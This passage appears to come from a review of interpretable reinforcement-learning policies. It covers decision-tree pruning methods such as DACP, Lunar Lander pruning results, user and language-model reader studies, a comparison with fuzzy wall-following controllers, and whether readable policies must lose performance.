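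The decision trees were pruned in three ways. The first limits the depth of the tree, and the second stops splitting wherever nearly all the examples call for the same action. The third, decision-tree adaptive constrained pruning (DACP), runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes the least visited ones. After each cut, a cleaning step merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, without changing the policy's behaviour.

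Rarely visited nodes can still matter, as a rule for an emergency does, so DACP accepts a cut only if the reward stays above a limit:

limit = min(max(previous reward − Δ, floor), ceiling).

Suppose the original tree earns a reward of 200, Δ is 10, the floor is 160 and the ceiling is 190. If the previous tree earned 185, the next must earn at least 175. If it earned 165, the next must earn at least 160. If it earned 230 by luck, the next needs only 190, so one good measurement does not block all further pruning. The loss can therefore build up in small steps, but only to 20 per cent of the original reward. The pseudocode in the appendix takes the smaller of the floor and the previous reward minus Δ, instead of the larger. With a previous reward of 165, it would accept 155, which is below the floor.

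In most tasks, reward fell gradually as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply once it became too small. DACP did best in most tasks. The cart-pole tree shrank from eight leaves to six with no loss of reward. In a few cases, such as Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm), pruning briefly raised the reward, perhaps by removing overfitted branches.

The published steps for continuous Lunar Lander show how uneven the path can be:

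| Leaves | Average reward | Spread between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

A tree with 32 leaves keeps 87 per cent of the reward with 3 per cent of the leaves, and does far better than one with 121. But removing one more leaf lowers the reward by 38 points, and the 33-leaf tree also does worse, so some of the 32-leaf tree's success is probably luck. Ringer and Tokic acknowledged that leaf count may be a poor guide to readability, since a larger tree with clear attributes can be easier to follow. They called for tests with users.

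### Stand-ins for a reader

Two related studies tested decision trees with people. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning worked with a decision tree for the game MsPacman, and the measures included how long they took to infer an action. The tree had outperformed the PPO network it imitated. The test covered one game and one kind of policy, so it can show whether people can use a tree, but not whether they would do better with rules or formulas.

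*ReShap* (2026) used a similar test with four questions and also recorded trust and time. One question gave the values of "Feature 2", "Feature 4" and "Feature 12" as 6909.615, 2007.798 and 15111.683. A person can follow such numbers down a tree to the right action without understanding what is happening in the game.

*ORCAID* (2026) also used language models as readers. Six freely available models scored rule-based approximations of a policy from 1 to 5 and picked a winner. They were told to give top marks for a minimal, well-justified number of parameters, so their judgments partly reflect a count of parameters.

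### How the two lines compare

The table sets the fuzzy controllers for wall following beside the distilled trees.

| | Fuzzy wall followers | Distilled trees |
|---|---|---|
| What the search optimises | a score for the state each command leads to, sometimes with a charge per rule | agreement with a teacher, then reward while pruning |
| How the policy grows | one rule for each combination of labels | one split at a time, where the examples differ |
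| What stands in for a reader | number of rules, form of the rules | leaves, bytes, computing time |
| Inputs | 4 | 2 to 452 |
| Vocabulary | 13 shared labels in the plainest controllers | a separate threshold at each split |
| Rules behind one command | up to 16 | 1 leaf |

A decision tree avoids the growth that made fuzzy rule bases so long, because it splits an input only where a split helps. It is also easier to apply by hand, since a balanced tree with 32 leaves needs five tests to choose an action, while a four-input fuzzy controller may require blending 16 rules. However, a tree has the sharp boundaries that fuzzy sets were meant to remove.

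A decision tree with 32 leaves also has 31 thresholds, which need not share values. It may test whether the wall is within 47 cm in one branch and within 52 cm in another, without a verbal label for either distance. Fuzzy controllers had the same problem when each rule had its own fuzzy sets, and neither leaf count nor program size measures it.

The two lines of work measure results on different scales. Wall-following errors measure distance and speed, while returns measure whatever the task's designer chose to reward. Following a wall is also much easier than walking on two legs, where the policy must control six joints at once, so the success of readable rules on one task is weak evidence of how they would do on the other. The number of inputs can also be misleading, since people had condensed the robot's sensors into four variables and the Atari policies received ready-made object positions.

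### Does a readable policy have to perform worse?

As with looser fuzzy rules, the argument that readable policies must perform worse is that a large network can represent more behaviours than a tree with 32 leaves. The results for Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Seaquest fit this argument, as does the sharp fall in reward that Ringer and Tokic found when they pruned too far. The loss in performance was greater with more inputs, and real robots tend to have many.

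The best small policy may already be good enough. Two fuzzy rules balanced a pole, a nine-coefficient formula can drive the mountain car, and a decision tree scored higher than its teacher at MsPacman. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof by Mansour and colleagues that a small oblique tree can solve any maze of a certain kind optimally. Mansour and colleagues concluded that no trade-off need exist there, but Kohler and colleagues object that they assumed such trees to be interpretable without checking.

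Distillation itself may cause part of the measured loss. The student copies a teacher whose strategy may work only in a large network, while a direct search could find a strategy that a small policy can carry out. Mania and colleagues showed in 2018 that random search can find linear policies that solve simulated robot tasks of the kind on which the distilled students fell behind on average. Hein and colleagues also searched for their rules directly, and the simpler rule base had the better return on the industrial benchmark. A fair test would compare distillation and direct search using the same small policy form and the same computing time.

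The answer also depends on what counts as a loss. The HalfCheetah tree earned 44 per cent less reward than its teacher, but its reward of 5,023 is well above the 3,000 at which Kohler and colleagues count the task as solved. By that standard, an engineer who needs the robot to run, but not as fast as possible, loses nothing. However, the tree could have as many as 1,024 leaves, far more than the 80 rules that already strained readers of wall-following controllers, and a version short enough to read would probably run more slowly.
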